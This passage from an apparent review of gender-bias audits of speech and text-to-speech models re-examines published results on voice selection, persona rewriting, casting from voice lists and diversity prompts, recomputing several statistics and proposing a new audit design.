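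Large audits also run many tests. Kuan and Lee made about 1,300 comparisons (109 occupations, three control groups, four models) with a 5% threshold, which would give about 65 significant results even if no occupation had any effect. These false positives are a concern for results that barely pass the threshold, but hardly for the strongest ones, such as those for nurses and fishermen. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results.

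Lin and colleagues also explain how to count independent observations. They tested how audio models respond to recordings of 91 actors, each of whom recorded dozens of clips. Because clips from the same actor resemble each other, the researchers treated the actor as the unit. They randomly reassigned the gender labels among the actors 10,000 times and checked how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one. Shuffling the labels of individual clips would have made weak results look stronger than they were. An auditor of voice selection should likewise treat each phrasing as the unit.

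### A voice that cannot change

Suppose an auditor plays a speech-to-speech model a recording of a man talking about nurseries, asks it to repeat the words, and checks whether the reply sounds more feminine than a reply about a neutral topic. If the model has only one built-in voice, the test will always find no bias, however strongly the model associates nurseries with women, because the reply can't sound more feminine.

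Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, designed an experiment around this problem. A language model wrote first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine topics in English, Spanish and Mandarin, without any word that revealed the speaker's gender. Spanish needed special care because adjectives such as *cansado* and *cansada* ("tired") reveal the speaker's gender. A male and a female synthetic voice read the same ten passages for each combination of language and topic type, making 180 recordings.

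Liu and colleagues first checked the recordings, because a TTS system might read a passage about nurseries in a softer tone. Two gender classifiers each identified the intended gender in all 180. The researchers then gave the recordings to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio, Google's Gemini 2.5 Live, and the open models GLM-4-Voice, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio-2-mini. In separate tasks, each model had to repeat, paraphrase, summarise and translate the passages, and name the speaker's gender.

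Pitch, formants and the raw scores of both classifiers were combined to detect small shifts in the replies. The classifiers' final probabilities can miss these shifts because, on clean synthetic speech, they are close to 0 or 1 and barely change when a voice becomes slightly more feminine.

The replies did not drift towards the stereotype. The average shift was −0.018 on the combined scale, with an uncertainty of 0.020. The three open models produce all speech in one built-in timbre, so they could not have failed the test, and the result is no evidence about them. The two commercial models, GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Live, generate their voices more freely, so some drift was possible even though the researchers kept each on one preset voice. Four of 44 comparisons for these two were significant, three of them in the direction of the stereotype. Chance alone would produce about two, and none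 of the four recurred in another task or language. This is modest evidence that the two commercial models don't drift much.

Then the researchers told the models to listen to the voice and say in one word whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Topic fits the voice | Neutral topic | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin | Odds ratio per step |
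|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 | 24.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 | 1.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 3.3 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 3.4 |

When the topic's gender stereotype didn't match the voice, GPT-4o-audio got the speaker's gender wrong 90% of the time across the three languages, compared with 2% when they matched. It could evidently tell the voices apart, but the topic affected its answers more than the voice did. The odds ratio in the last column is the factor by which the odds of answering "female" rose, for the same voice, with each step from a masculine to a neutral to a feminine topic.

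The 90% figure applies only to the worst model. Liu and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that every model judges gender from the content and not the voice. Every model leaned towards the topic, but Kimi-Audio made no mistakes when voice and topic clashed in English or Spanish, so it must have relied on the voice there. GLM-4-Voice made so many mistakes when voice and topic matched that it may have been bad at identifying gender from a voice. The two commercial models have similar odds ratios but very different error rates, which is another reason to publish both measures.

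The topic also influenced pronouns in summaries, where the prompt required "he" or "she". GPT-4o-audio used "she" in 8% of its summaries of masculine topics and 52% of those of feminine topics. For Step-Audio-2-mini, the figures were 26% and 86%. When the models could keep the first person, as in paraphrases, they hardly ever revealed a guess about gender, so an audit that used only such tasks would also have produced a clean result.

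Only one person checked the passages, and the experiment used one voice per gender in each language, so the results may partly reflect those six voices. But a gap as wide as 2% to 90% is unlikely to come from quirks in the voices.

A wrong guess about a speaker can also lead to the wrong voice. If a dubbing system guesses the speaker's gender from the topic and picks a stock voice to match, a man talking about nurseries could end up with a woman's voice. An audit of the TTS component alone would find no error, because the component would have used the correct voice for the label it received.

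The best protection against a misleading clean result is to show that the test can detect a voice that changes with gender cues. Puhach and colleagues did this for Bark using sentences with names. Bark used a female voice 80% of the time for women's names and a male voice 89% of the time for men's, so its weak response to professions is a real finding. A model with a fixed voice would fail this check because its voice would not change with the name. The auditor should then ask which voice the company fixed, for which product, and why, since a permanently female assistant will pass any test for changes in voice.

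### When a habit looks like neutrality

Kim and colleagues tested ten models in the role of a teammate in an online game. Each model read a short description of the situation, heard another player's proposal, and saw two pictures of that player, one male-presenting and one female-presenting. It then had to choose the appearance that would make it more likely to follow the proposal. The test combined 35 situations, ten voices and 16 pairs of pictures, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 11,200 trials per model.

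Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the picture to the voice in 98% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest of Google's four models, did so in 52%, close to chance. These models associated gender only weakly with the situation, but they strongly associated the gender of a person's voice with the gender of their appearance.

The open model Qwen2.5-Omni showed the opposite pattern from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It matched voice and picture only 55% of the time, but it picked the male character in 69% of high-stakes situations and 49% of low-stakes ones, whichever voice it heard. It picked the male character 93% of the time for an urgent order to eliminate an opponent and 37% of the time for a request to give away a rare item. Testing only voice matching would have found little bias in Qwen2.5-Omni, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would have passed a test of role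 stereotypes alone.

Other open models looked neutral on both tests only because they chose by position. When the picture that matched the voice came second, one version of Google's Gemma 3n still chose the first picture 98% of the time. InteractiveOmni nearly always chose the second picture. Each gender came first equally often, so these habits produced a nearly 50:50 split. If a real product's list of voices or characters always started with a male one, the same habit would consistently favour one gender. Auditors should therefore vary the order and report how often the model picks each position.

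It's debatable whether matching voice and appearance is a bias. Kim and colleagues point out that it could count as respecting the gender a player conveys, but it disadvantages people whose voice and appearance don't fit the same category. A role stereotype is harder to defend, since being in a dangerous situation isn't evidence of a player's gender.

### The AI's voice and the user's voice

The audits by Kuan and Lee, Puhach and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues examine the voice an AI is given. Kim and colleagues instead tested how a model treats a person because of that person's voice. These questions are easy to confuse because both involve gender, voices and speech models.

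*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports bias based on the user's voice. The researchers played 1,370 recordings to eight audio models, with each sentence spoken by both a woman and a man of similar age and accent. The models chose which of two words better described the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant". Gemini 2.5 Pro most strongly favoured the stereotyped occupation, with an odds ratio of about 1.9. When the researchers replaced the recordings with text and a typically male or female name, the odds ratio was about 1.3, so the voice had more effect than the name.

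| | Bias in the AI's voice | Bias towards the user's voice |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor varies | Job, personality or topic | The speaker's voice, with the same words |
| What the auditor records | Whether the output voice sounds female or male | What the system writes, recommends or chooses |
| Audits | Kuan and Lee; Puhach and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Holtermann and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |

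Liu and colleagues' experiment belongs in both columns, so it could have a clean result on one question and a bad one on the other. A company can also fix one problem without fixing the other. Giving an assistant an ambiguous voice won't change the careers it suggests to women, and suggesting the same careers to everyone won't change a receptionist's default voice.

A clean result can also mislead in audits of how models respond to users' voices. In Holtermann and colleagues' study, Llama-Omni and Voxtral showed no significant bias, but they identified the speaker's gender correctly only 36% and 53.5% of the time, respectively, and a model can't discriminate by gender if it can't recognise it. Models that were good at recognising gender also chose stereotyped words more often, so a clean result for a weak model is little evidence that its successor will be unbiased.

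An audit's result also depends on the task it tests. Lin and colleagues gave 12 audio models five open-ended tasks and scored how much the answers differed between male and female speakers, from 0 for identical answers to 100 for no overlap. The average score was 1.9 when the model reviewed a job candidate and 14.0 when it suggested hobbies. A company that tested only the job task could report almost no gender bias, even if the same model recommended baking to women and martial arts to men.

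A refusal can also hide a bias. GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to name the speaker's gender in Holtermann and colleagues' study, but OpenAI's model gave a usable answer for 169 of 180 recordings in Liu and colleagues' study. The two studies may have used different model versions or worded the request differently. A refusal shows only that the model won't state the speaker's gender, and the pronouns in Liu and colleagues' summaries are a reason to test how it uses its guess.

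All these audits cover models that companies have since replaced. Liu and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested GPT-4o-audio, from a 2024 family, and Gemini 2.5, from 2025. Kim and colleagues tested the newest model in any of the audits, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. We can't assume that newer models are less biased, because the more capable models often did worse. Liu and colleagues found the largest odds ratios in the two commercial models, and Holtermann and colleagues found the most pronounced bias in the larger models. Several audits have published their prompts or recordings, so anyone with access to a newer model could repeat them, after checking that the model can change its voice at all.

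## Does a language model add stereotypes when it turns a persona into a voice?

Language models probably do add stereotypes when they turn a persona into a voice, but the direct evidence is limited. In the main experiment on this step, a ChatGPT model rewrote personas as descriptions of voices. Most of the personas mentioned no gender, but the model made about twice as many voices male as female, and it described the female voices as warm far more often than the male ones. That result seems to rest on only about 100 personas. Much larger audits show that language models also write skewed personas, and the skew can carry over into the voice.

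### Two ways to rewrite a persona

Lee and colleagues used a language model to rewrite personas as style prompts because persona datasets describe what people do and care about, and Parler-TTS works poorly with that kind of text. In a test with 1,000 pairs of personas and sentences, speech-recognition software made about 22 errors per 100 words on speech generated from the original personas and about 17 on speech generated from the rewritten ones.

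The researchers tried two kinds of instruction. In closed-ended prompting, the language model chooses from listed options for gender ("male, female"), accent, speaking rate, pitch and tone, and writes one sentence with its choices. The main text also lists age, but the printed template has no age option, so the TTS model determines how old the voice sounds. In open-ended prompting, the language model reads two examples and then writes one or two sentences of its own. The examples describe a woman speaking in a "gentle, empathetic" tone and a man in a "calm and knowledgeable" one, so the instructions already contain a stereotype. The researchers analyzed bias only for the closed-ended method.

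Lee and colleagues identify the rewriter only as the "ChatGPT API". OpenAI has offered many models through that service, so readers can't tell which one produced the results or repeat the experiment exactly.

| Gender in the text | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 10% | 64% |
| Female | 9% | 33% |
| Unspecified or uncertain | 81% | 3% |

Much of the fall from 81% to 3% comes from the menu, which has no "unspecified" option. The split between male and female is more informative. If the personas that already had a gender kept it, the language model made 54 of the other 78 male, or 69%. With 100 personas, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand if both genders were equally likely.

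These percentages describe the written prompts, not the audio. A TTS model given no gender still has to produce some voice, and which gender it produces more often can depend on the model. For the occupation "pilot", one of the Parler-TTS versions that Kuan and Lee tested produced mostly male voices and another produced mostly female ones. To show that the rewriter made the voices more male, researchers would have to compare recordings made with and without it.

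### About a hundred personas

A reader might assume that the bias analysis used all 1,000 personas. The published percentages suggest otherwise. Among male voices, the shares for the four kinds of tone are 41.3%, 14.3%, 36.5% and 7.9%, which are exactly 26, 9, 23 and 5 out of 63. The female shares fit 34 voices just as neatly, and so do all the figures for pitch. Only about one in sixteen of the possible one-decimal percentages is a whole number out of 63, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Adding the 3% without a gender gives 100 personas. (The main gender table implies 64 and 33, so one persona seems to have changed sides.)

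On those counts, some of the differences between male and female voices are statistically significant and one is not. The last column gives the chi-square total, which is usually considered significant above 3.84.

| Attribute | Male voices (63) | Female voices (34) | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive tone | 9 (14%) | 15 (44%) | 10.6 |
| Cognitive and analytical tone | 26 (41%) | 8 (24%) | 3.1 |
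| High pitch | 17 (27%) | 21 (62%) | 11.2 |
| Low pitch | 26 (41%) | 5 (15%) | 7.2 |

The link between female voices and warm tones is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The odds of a warm tone were about five times as high for a female voice, though the data are consistent with anything from about twice to thirteen times. The link between male voices and analytical tones could be chance. The pitch results are harder to interpret because women's voices are higher on average, and it is unknown whether "high" in the language model's output means high for a woman or high for a person in general.

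The results for speed are unusable. Lee and colleagues write that 61% of the prompts asked for fast speech, but their breakdown gives 35% for male voices and 23% for female voices, so the combined figure cannot be 61%. The figures in the male row also fit a total of 97 cases instead of 63. Since 97 is the number of male and female voices together, the row may be mislabelled and cover both.

### Jobs as a rival explanation

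Many of the personas have occupations, and an occupation can influence the voice's gender and tone separately. Suppose that 40 of the 97 personas had caring jobs, and that the language model gave 25 of them female voices and 15 male ones. Suppose also that it gave a warm tone only to carers, and to 60% of them regardless of gender. Then 15 female and 9 male voices would be warm, as in the table, even though gender had no direct effect on tone.

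The model would still be following a stereotype in this invented case, since it would give a female voice to 63% of carers and only 16% of everyone else. But to fix this, a developer would need to change how the model assigns gender to jobs. Telling it to treat men's and women's tones alike would achieve nothing.

Occupations might also explain some of the overall male majority. If the sample contained many programmers and financial experts, a selector that copied the real workforce would choose more male than female voices. Lee and colleagues did not break their results down by job, so we can't tell whether 64% is more or less than such a selector would produce.

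The researchers printed five personas that gave no gender. The nurse, the veterinarian and a researcher "or geographer" got female voices, all warm and supportive. The programmer and the financial expert got male voices, both analytical. The geographer's persona is about rock formations and mapping data and contains nothing especially warm, so the tone of that voice seems to match its gender and not the job. This is a single case, though, from a set that the researchers chose to illustrate bias.

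A better test would give the rewriter three versions of each persona: the original, one with an added sentence saying the person is a woman, and one with an added sentence saying the person is a man. If the rewriter then gave the female geographer a warm voice and the male geographer an analytical one, their job could not explain the difference.

### Personas that are already skewed

Developers often get a language model to write the personas too. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Each profile had a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The researchers put the total at over 1.5 million. (Their stated 10,000 profiles per job for three models and 1,000 for DeepSeek come to about 1.27 million, which is still plenty.)

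The models mostly gave each occupation a single gender. With DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. More than 90% of profiles had the same gender in 31 of the 41 occupations with GPT-4, and in 20 with Gemini.

The researchers measured this with entropy, which for a job with a share p of women is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The measure is 0 when everybody has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. The average for the real occupations was 0.66, about what a job with 17% women or 17% men would have. Mistral's average was 0.15, which corresponds to a job with about 2% women or 2% men.

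The models sometimes chose the gender that goes against the stereotype. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, most personas had the gender that is in the minority in the real workforce, and in 20 of those 27 that gender was female. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, against 15% in the workforce. So a system that gave voices to Gemini's personas might give most engineers female voices, while one that used another model's personas might give female voices to almost none.

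It is less clear whether the models overrepresent women in general. In a regression that pools all four models, their share of women is about 6 percentage points below the real share in a typical occupation, but in separate regressions for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek it is 7 to 11 points above. The finding that the models assign each job a single gender holds either way.

A persona's ethnicity could also affect the voice's accent. On average, the models overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, compared with their real shares, and underrepresented white workers by 31 and Black workers by 9. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic. In the persona experiment, the rewriter gave 90% of voices a North American or British accent. It gave the financial expert a Canadian accent, apparently because the persona was interested in Canadian currency. Nobody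 seems to have tested whether a rewriter would infer an accent from "Hispanic" in the same way. If it did, it would add a stereotype about speech to the one about jobs, since ethnicity doesn't determine how someone speaks.

The profiles also had an age field, but the audit concentrated on gender, ethnicity and pay.

### Characters without a gender

A writer can leave a character's gender unstated, but a speaking voice usually suggests one. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six language models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination and the randomness setting, and collected 23,800 stories. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on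 200 stories.

| Who finished the story | No gender | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

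The human comparison group was 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*, who may not be typical. Finkley and colleagues say the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine animal. But the people saw only stories about a river, and in the models' river stories the share of feminine animals was 2.8%, so the gap is a little under five times, which is still large. GPT-5.1's stories were also more masculine than those of the older GPT-4o, so newer models are not necessarily more balanced.

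Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models to avoid gender as a safeguard, and argue that this hides the bias without removing it. Leaving an animal's gender unstated in a printed story has some merit, since readers can imagine the animal as they like. Audiobook listeners mostly lose that freedom, because the software has to give the animal a voice.

If the voice always matches whatever gender the text states, the share of female voices is

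female voices = f + u × q

where f is the share of characters written as female, u the share with no gender, and q the share of those that the casting software voices as female. Across the six models, f was 2.2% and u was 57.2%.

| How the software voices animals without a gender | q | Female voices overall |
|---|---|---|
| In the same proportion as the animals with a gender | 5% | 5% |
| As the ChatGPT rewriter seems to have treated personas | 31% | 20% |
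| By tossing a coin | 50% | 31% |
| As needed for equal shares | 84% | 50% |

Perfectly fair casting would therefore still leave more than two male voices for every female one. With GPT-5.1's stories, even software that gave every unspecified animal a female voice would produce only 35% female voices. An auditor who checked only the casting would find nothing wrong, because each voice would match its character.

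These audits show that generated characters can follow stereotypes. Finkley and colleagues also worry about what children learn from such stories, but they did not study readers.

### Casting from a fixed list

Many systems choose a voice from a fixed list rather than describing a new one. *Deep Dubbing* (2025), a paper on automatic audiobooks, reports that existing methods typically work this way. Researchers have built several systems in which a language model chooses the voice, and they have tested whether the voices fit but not whether the choices are stereotyped.

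In *PodAgent*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 invent the guests for a podcast and match each speaker to one of 222 voices. Six listeners judged whether each voice in 40 segments suited its role, and 87.4% passed. A listener who expects a physicist to sound like a middle-aged man will pass that voice and may fail a young woman's, so a system could raise its score by following stereotypes more closely.

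The problem is worse when a model also grades the voice choices. *AuDirector* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Gemini 3 Pro writes a profile of each character. Other software narrows a library of 320 voices to those whose descriptions best match the profile, and Gemini picks one. Gemini also wrote the voice descriptions, which people then checked, and scored how well each voice fitted the profile, including its gender and age. If Gemini associated engineers with men, it could write "male" into an engineer's profile, choose a male voice and then give the match full marks. Ten human listeners also preferred the system's matches to those of two earlier systems, so the casting is probably good in the ordinary sense, but their ratings can't show whether it is stereotyped.

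A language model has less to guess when it works from a novel. *S-VoCAL* (Berthe-Pardo, Michel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two small language models infer the traits of characters from 192 books published before 1940. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored above 0.99 for gender and about 0.8 for age, which was sorted into four groups (child, teenager, adult and senior). Always answering "adult" would have scored 0.66 for age. Old novels usually reveal a character's gender through pronouns, and the models may have memorised the famous ones, so the result is weak evidence of how models handle personas that leave gender open. Some systems tell the language model to fill such gaps. *MultiActor-Audiobook* (2025), for example, instructs it to use "reasonable imagination" when a story doesn't describe a character's looks or intonation.

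Commercial products now do this kind of casting too. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Character Casting in Audiobooks* describes software that finds the characters in a manuscript and proposes a voice for each from a library of more than 10,000. The author can preview and swap the voices, which is a safeguard. But according to ElevenLabs' *How to make a full cast audiobook*, the software has already filtered the shortlist by traits such as the character's age and gender. If it mistakes a female surgeon for a man, the author may see only male voices and never think to look for a female one.

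### An audit that nobody seems to have run

No published audit appears to have tested whether the flagship models of 2026 follow stereotypes when they choose from a fixed list of named voices. In the closest experiment, Kim and colleagues had models choose between a male and a female picture of a player in response to a voice, rather than choose the voice itself. An audit of voice selection would be inexpensive because the model reads a list and answers in text, so the auditor doesn't need to generate speech.

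The list of voices a model chooses from can itself skew the result. For *REALITYTEST*, one researcher labelled ten built-in GPT-4o-audio voices by ear, six as female, three as male and one as neutral. A model choosing among them at random would pick a female voice 60% of the time. An auditor could avoid this imbalance by using 24 voices, four for each combination of two genders and three age bands, after a panel of listeners had confirmed how old and how feminine each one sounded.

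The descriptions in a voice catalogue matter as much as the voices. Suppose nine out of ten "warm" voices are female and nine out of ten "authoritative" ones are male. A model that ignored gender but gave nurses a warm voice 90% of the time and an authoritative one otherwise would still give them a female voice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The stereotype would come from the catalogue and the link between nursing and warmth. To separate this from a preference for female voices, an auditor would attach each description equally often to female and male voices. A second run with the catalogue's real names and descriptions would show what customers get.

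The personas would cover perhaps 30 occupations and 10 neutral descriptions, without revealing a gender. Each would be worded 20 ways, and the model would choose a voice ten times for each wording, making 8,000 choices per model. If the share of female voices varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the margin of error for each occupation would be about 7 points. The auditor would shuffle the list of voices every time, because some of the models that Kim and colleagues tested chose by position. The auditor would also include a few personas with a stated gender to check that the model can respond to one.

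Testing for age stereotypes requires separate cues, such as "retired" or "in a first job", and the auditor would record listeners' estimates of each chosen voice's age in years. Since "retired" does imply an older person, the auditor would look for differences between jobs. If retired engineers got voices that sounded 65 and retired nurses got voices that sounded 45, the model would be treating the same cue differently depending on the job.

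Finally, the auditor would run everything twice, once with the bare persona and once after asking the model to write a character profile, as Ren and colleagues do. If the second run produced more male engineers, the profile would be the step to change.

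## Do speech models give different occupations and traits different genders?

Some speech models give different jobs different genders, at least when the jobs are strongly stereotyped. Parler-TTS and PromptTTS++, which both take a written description of the voice, usually make midwives sound female and give nurses a female voice much more often than fishermen or electricians. With VoxInstruct and Bark, the voice's gender hardly varies by job. For less stereotyped jobs, the results can change with the wording of the prompt, and asking for diversity often makes the voices more female instead of more mixed. These models all date from 2023 or 2024. Audits of newer models have examined age and voice variety, but none seems to have repeated the test with jobs.

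### Jobs in Parler-TTS

The largest audit, by Kuan and Lee, covers four versions of Parler-TTS. Large v1 has 2.2 billion parameters and Mini v1 has 880 million, and both were trained on 45,000 hours of speech. Mini v0.1 is the same size as Mini v1 but was trained on only 10,500 hours. Mini Expresso is Mini v0.1 with extra training on expressive speech. The researchers took some of their 109 occupations from an existing test of gender bias in text and asked GPT-4o for gender-stereotyped jobs to supply the rest, so the sample leans towards jobs where bias is likely.

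The table gives the percentage of clips with a female voice, out of 500 for each job and model.

| Style prompt | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| Midwife | 99 | 99 | 87 | 100 |
| Nurse | 99 | 99 | 76 | 97 |
| Sheriff | 99 | 97 | 74 | 96 |
| Firefighter | 95 | 88 | 17 | 44 |
| Electrician | 63 | 89 | 10 | 32 |
| Carpenter | 41 | 52 | 12 | 40 |
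| Fisherman | 10 | 50 | 15 | 39 |

Nurses and midwives are the clearest cases. All four models gave them more female voices than any of the three control groups.

The results for stereotypically male occupations are less consistent than Kuan and Lee suggest. They write that fisherman, electrician, plumber, carpenter and mechanic consistently show a strong bias towards men, but only Large v1 fits that description throughout. Mini v1 gave electricians a female voice more often than it did by default. In Mini v0.1, the only significant difference for fishermen was towards women, with 15% of their voices female against an average of 10% for prompts like "Act like a person". Mini Expresso gave fishermen more female voices than it did with no prompt, but fewer than it did after neutral sentences (64%).

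Some of the differences between models come from their different starting shares of female voices. Kuan and Lee observe that Large v1 shows more male bias for masculine jobs, while Mini v0.1 shows more female bias for feminine ones. But Large v1 starts at 76% female, so it has little room to become more female, and Mini v0.1 starts at 12%, so it has little room to become more male. Which model the word "nurse" affected more depends on the measure. The effect was larger on Mini v0.1 by standardised residuals (10.8 versus 7.5), but larger on Large v1 by odds ratios (about 53 versus about 23), although the 53 is based on only three male nurses in 500 clips.

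Several results don't fit any stereotype. Large v1 gave female voices to 95% of firefighters, 93% of CEOs and 92% of welders, all above its default, though the prompt "Act like a person" also produced 93%. All four models gave most sheriffs female voices. Both v1 models gave manicurists female voices less often than their defaults, at 61% in Large v1 and 53% in Mini v1. Spelling may play a part, because Parler-TTS reads prompts with software that can split a word into pieces, and "sheriff" begins with "she" while "manicurist" begins with "man". Nobody seems to have tested this guess, but an auditor could easily do so by swapping in synonyms such as "police chief" and "nail technician".

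The researchers also measured emotion and speaking rate, and found no significant differences between jobs in either. In these models, a job title mostly affects who seems to be speaking.

### Asking for diversity

Kuan and Lee then tried to reduce the bias in 27 of the occupations by adding a phrase to the style prompt. They tested "paying attention to diversity", "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female", and "if all individuals can be [occupation] irrespective of their gender". They concluded that these phrases are neither effective enough nor reliable across models, and that some reverse the bias.

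They report the results as changes in standardised residuals, which are hard to picture. Each residual depends on the female share among the control clips, the clips from the original prompt, and the clips from the prompt with the added phrase. The first two shares are known, so the third can be inferred, which is how the shares below were obtained. For each one, a single value reproduces the published changes for all three control groups, within rounding.

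| Model and job | No phrase | "Diversity" | "Male or female" | "Irrespective of their gender" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large v1, nurse | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Large v1, fisherman | 10% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Mini v0.1, nurse | 76% | 62% | 95% | 65% |
| Mini v0.1, fisherman | 15% | 15% | 95% | 24% |

In Large v1, every phrase moved the voices for fishermen towards the model's default of 76% female, but none produced more than a few male voices for nurses. So a developer who added "paying attention to diversity" would get a mix of male and female voices for fishermen but still mostly female voices for nurses.

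In Mini v0.1, the phrase "can be male or female" raised the share of female voices from 15% to about 95% for fishermen, and to 95% for nurses. The model may have treated the word "female" as a request for a female voice, since the descriptions that Parler-TTS learned from often state the speaker's gender. That would also explain why the phrase that mentions gender without naming one had a much weaker effect on fishermen in this model.

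Whether the phrase worked depends on the standard used. The gap between nurses and fishermen in Mini v0.1 fell from 61 points to zero, so the job no longer affected the voice. But the voices were further from an equal split between male and female than before, because nearly all of them now sounded female.

The published signs are also confusing. Kuan and Lee say that a negative change means the bias grew, but the signs seem to be reversed for jobs that lean female. For midwives in Mini v0.1, "paying attention to diversity" produced a change of −4.07. Making every midwife female would have raised the residual by only about 3.7, so the female share must have fallen, from 87% to about 73%. The phrase therefore reduced the stereotype, although the stated convention would count the change as an increase.

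### The high-status, reckless nurse

Kuan and Lee's prompts used only the job as a cue. Chen and colleagues also tested social status and personality, using four models: Parler-TTS Large, Parler-TTS Mini, PromptTTS++ and VoxInstruct. Their 69 descriptions covered two levels of status, 27 careers and 40 personality words, eight for each of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then selected the two most female-leaning and two most male-leaning careers, chose four personality words the same way, and combined the careers and personality words with each other and with high or low status.

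The models responded very differently to single cues. PromptTTS++ gave careers that lean female a female voice almost 100% of the time, and careers that lean male only 3% of the time. VoxInstruct gave the same two groups a female voice 73% and 70% of the time, so the career hardly mattered.

Status affected the gender of the voice in some models, but often not in line with the stereotype that men have higher status. High status produced more female voices than low status in VoxInstruct (72% against 37%) and Parler Large (83% against 25%), and status made no real difference in Parler Mini. In PromptTTS++, high status produced no female voices and low status produced 12%. Each level of status had only one description, so these differences may be due to particular words as much as to status.

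Personality words mostly produced no clear pattern. PromptTTS++ gave nearly all of them male voices, whichever trait they described. In VoxInstruct, the average share of female voices for each of the five traits ranged only from 66% to 76%.

PromptTTS++ nearly always gave "nurse" alone a female-sounding voice, but it usually gave a high-status, reckless nurse a male-sounding one. The group results help show which cue was responsible.

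| Cues in the prompt (PromptTTS++) | Female voices |
|---|---|
| Female-leaning career | about 100% |
| Female-leaning career, male-leaning personality | 100% |
| Female-leaning career, high status | 40% |
| Female-leaning career, high status, male-leaning personality | 17% |
| Female-leaning career, low status, male-leaning personality | 100% |
| Female-leaning career, high status, female-leaning personality | 100% |

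A male-leaning personality did not change the career's female voice unless the prompt also gave the person high status. High status alone cut the share of female voices to 40%, and the two together cut it to 17%. A female-leaning personality brought it back to 100%. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that testing "nurse" alone would mislead an auditor, but their conclusion that male-leaning cues systematically override the rest is too strong, because the male-leaning personality had no effect on its own.

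Chen and colleagues give 17% for the reckless nurse, but this is also the average over four combinations of career and personality, so it may describe the group rather than that nurse. None of the other three models flipped. Their shares with the same kinds of cue were 85% (VoxInstruct), 91% (Parler Large) and 88% (Parler Mini).

### How large is the interaction?

Chen and colleagues' interaction score is the log-odds for a pair of cues minus the sum for the single cues. For three cues, they subtract the pairwise interactions as well:

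interaction = L(all three) − [L(status) + L(career) + L(personality)] − [sum of the three pairwise interactions]

where L is the log-odds of a female voice.

But log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, and PromptTTS++ often produced exactly those shares. The researchers must have substituted other values, which the paper doesn't report. The published results suggest that they treated 0% as 1%, which has log-odds of −4.60, and 100% as 99%. High status and the most male-leaning careers each gave 0% alone and 20% together, and 20% has log-odds of −1.39. The interaction is then −1.39 − (−4.60 − 4.60) = 7.81, the published figure. The same assumption reproduces the other PromptTTS++ values that can be checked.

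For the high-status nurse group, the arithmetic is

−1.59 − [−4.60 + 4.60 − 4.60] − [−0.41 + 4.60 + 4.60] = −5.78

which again matches. Had the researchers replaced 0% with 0.1% instead, the first interaction would have been about 12.4 instead of 7.81, and the second −8.1 instead of −5.78. Neither cut-off is more correct. When none of 100 clips has a female voice, the true share could be anything from zero to about 3%.

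The cut-off can create an interaction even where the voices did not change. High status alone gave 0% female voices, as did the male-leaning personality words alone and the two together. The published interaction is still +4.60, well above the 2.8 that Chen and colleagues require for a strong one, only because two cues can't push a share below zero. Plain percentages, like those in the table above, avoid the problem.

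The personality results may also rest on fewer clips than reported. Chen and colleagues say they made 100 clips for each word, but all 20 of the shares they print for individual personality words are multiples of 5%. That would be very unlikely with 100 clips but expected with 20. With 20 clips, a word that truly gives a female voice half the time will often score anywhere from 30% to 70%. Some of the most extreme scores were therefore probably due to chance, and those words would have moved back towards the middle when tested again. In the second stage, the formula would count that movement as an interaction between cues.

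### Text encoders and training data

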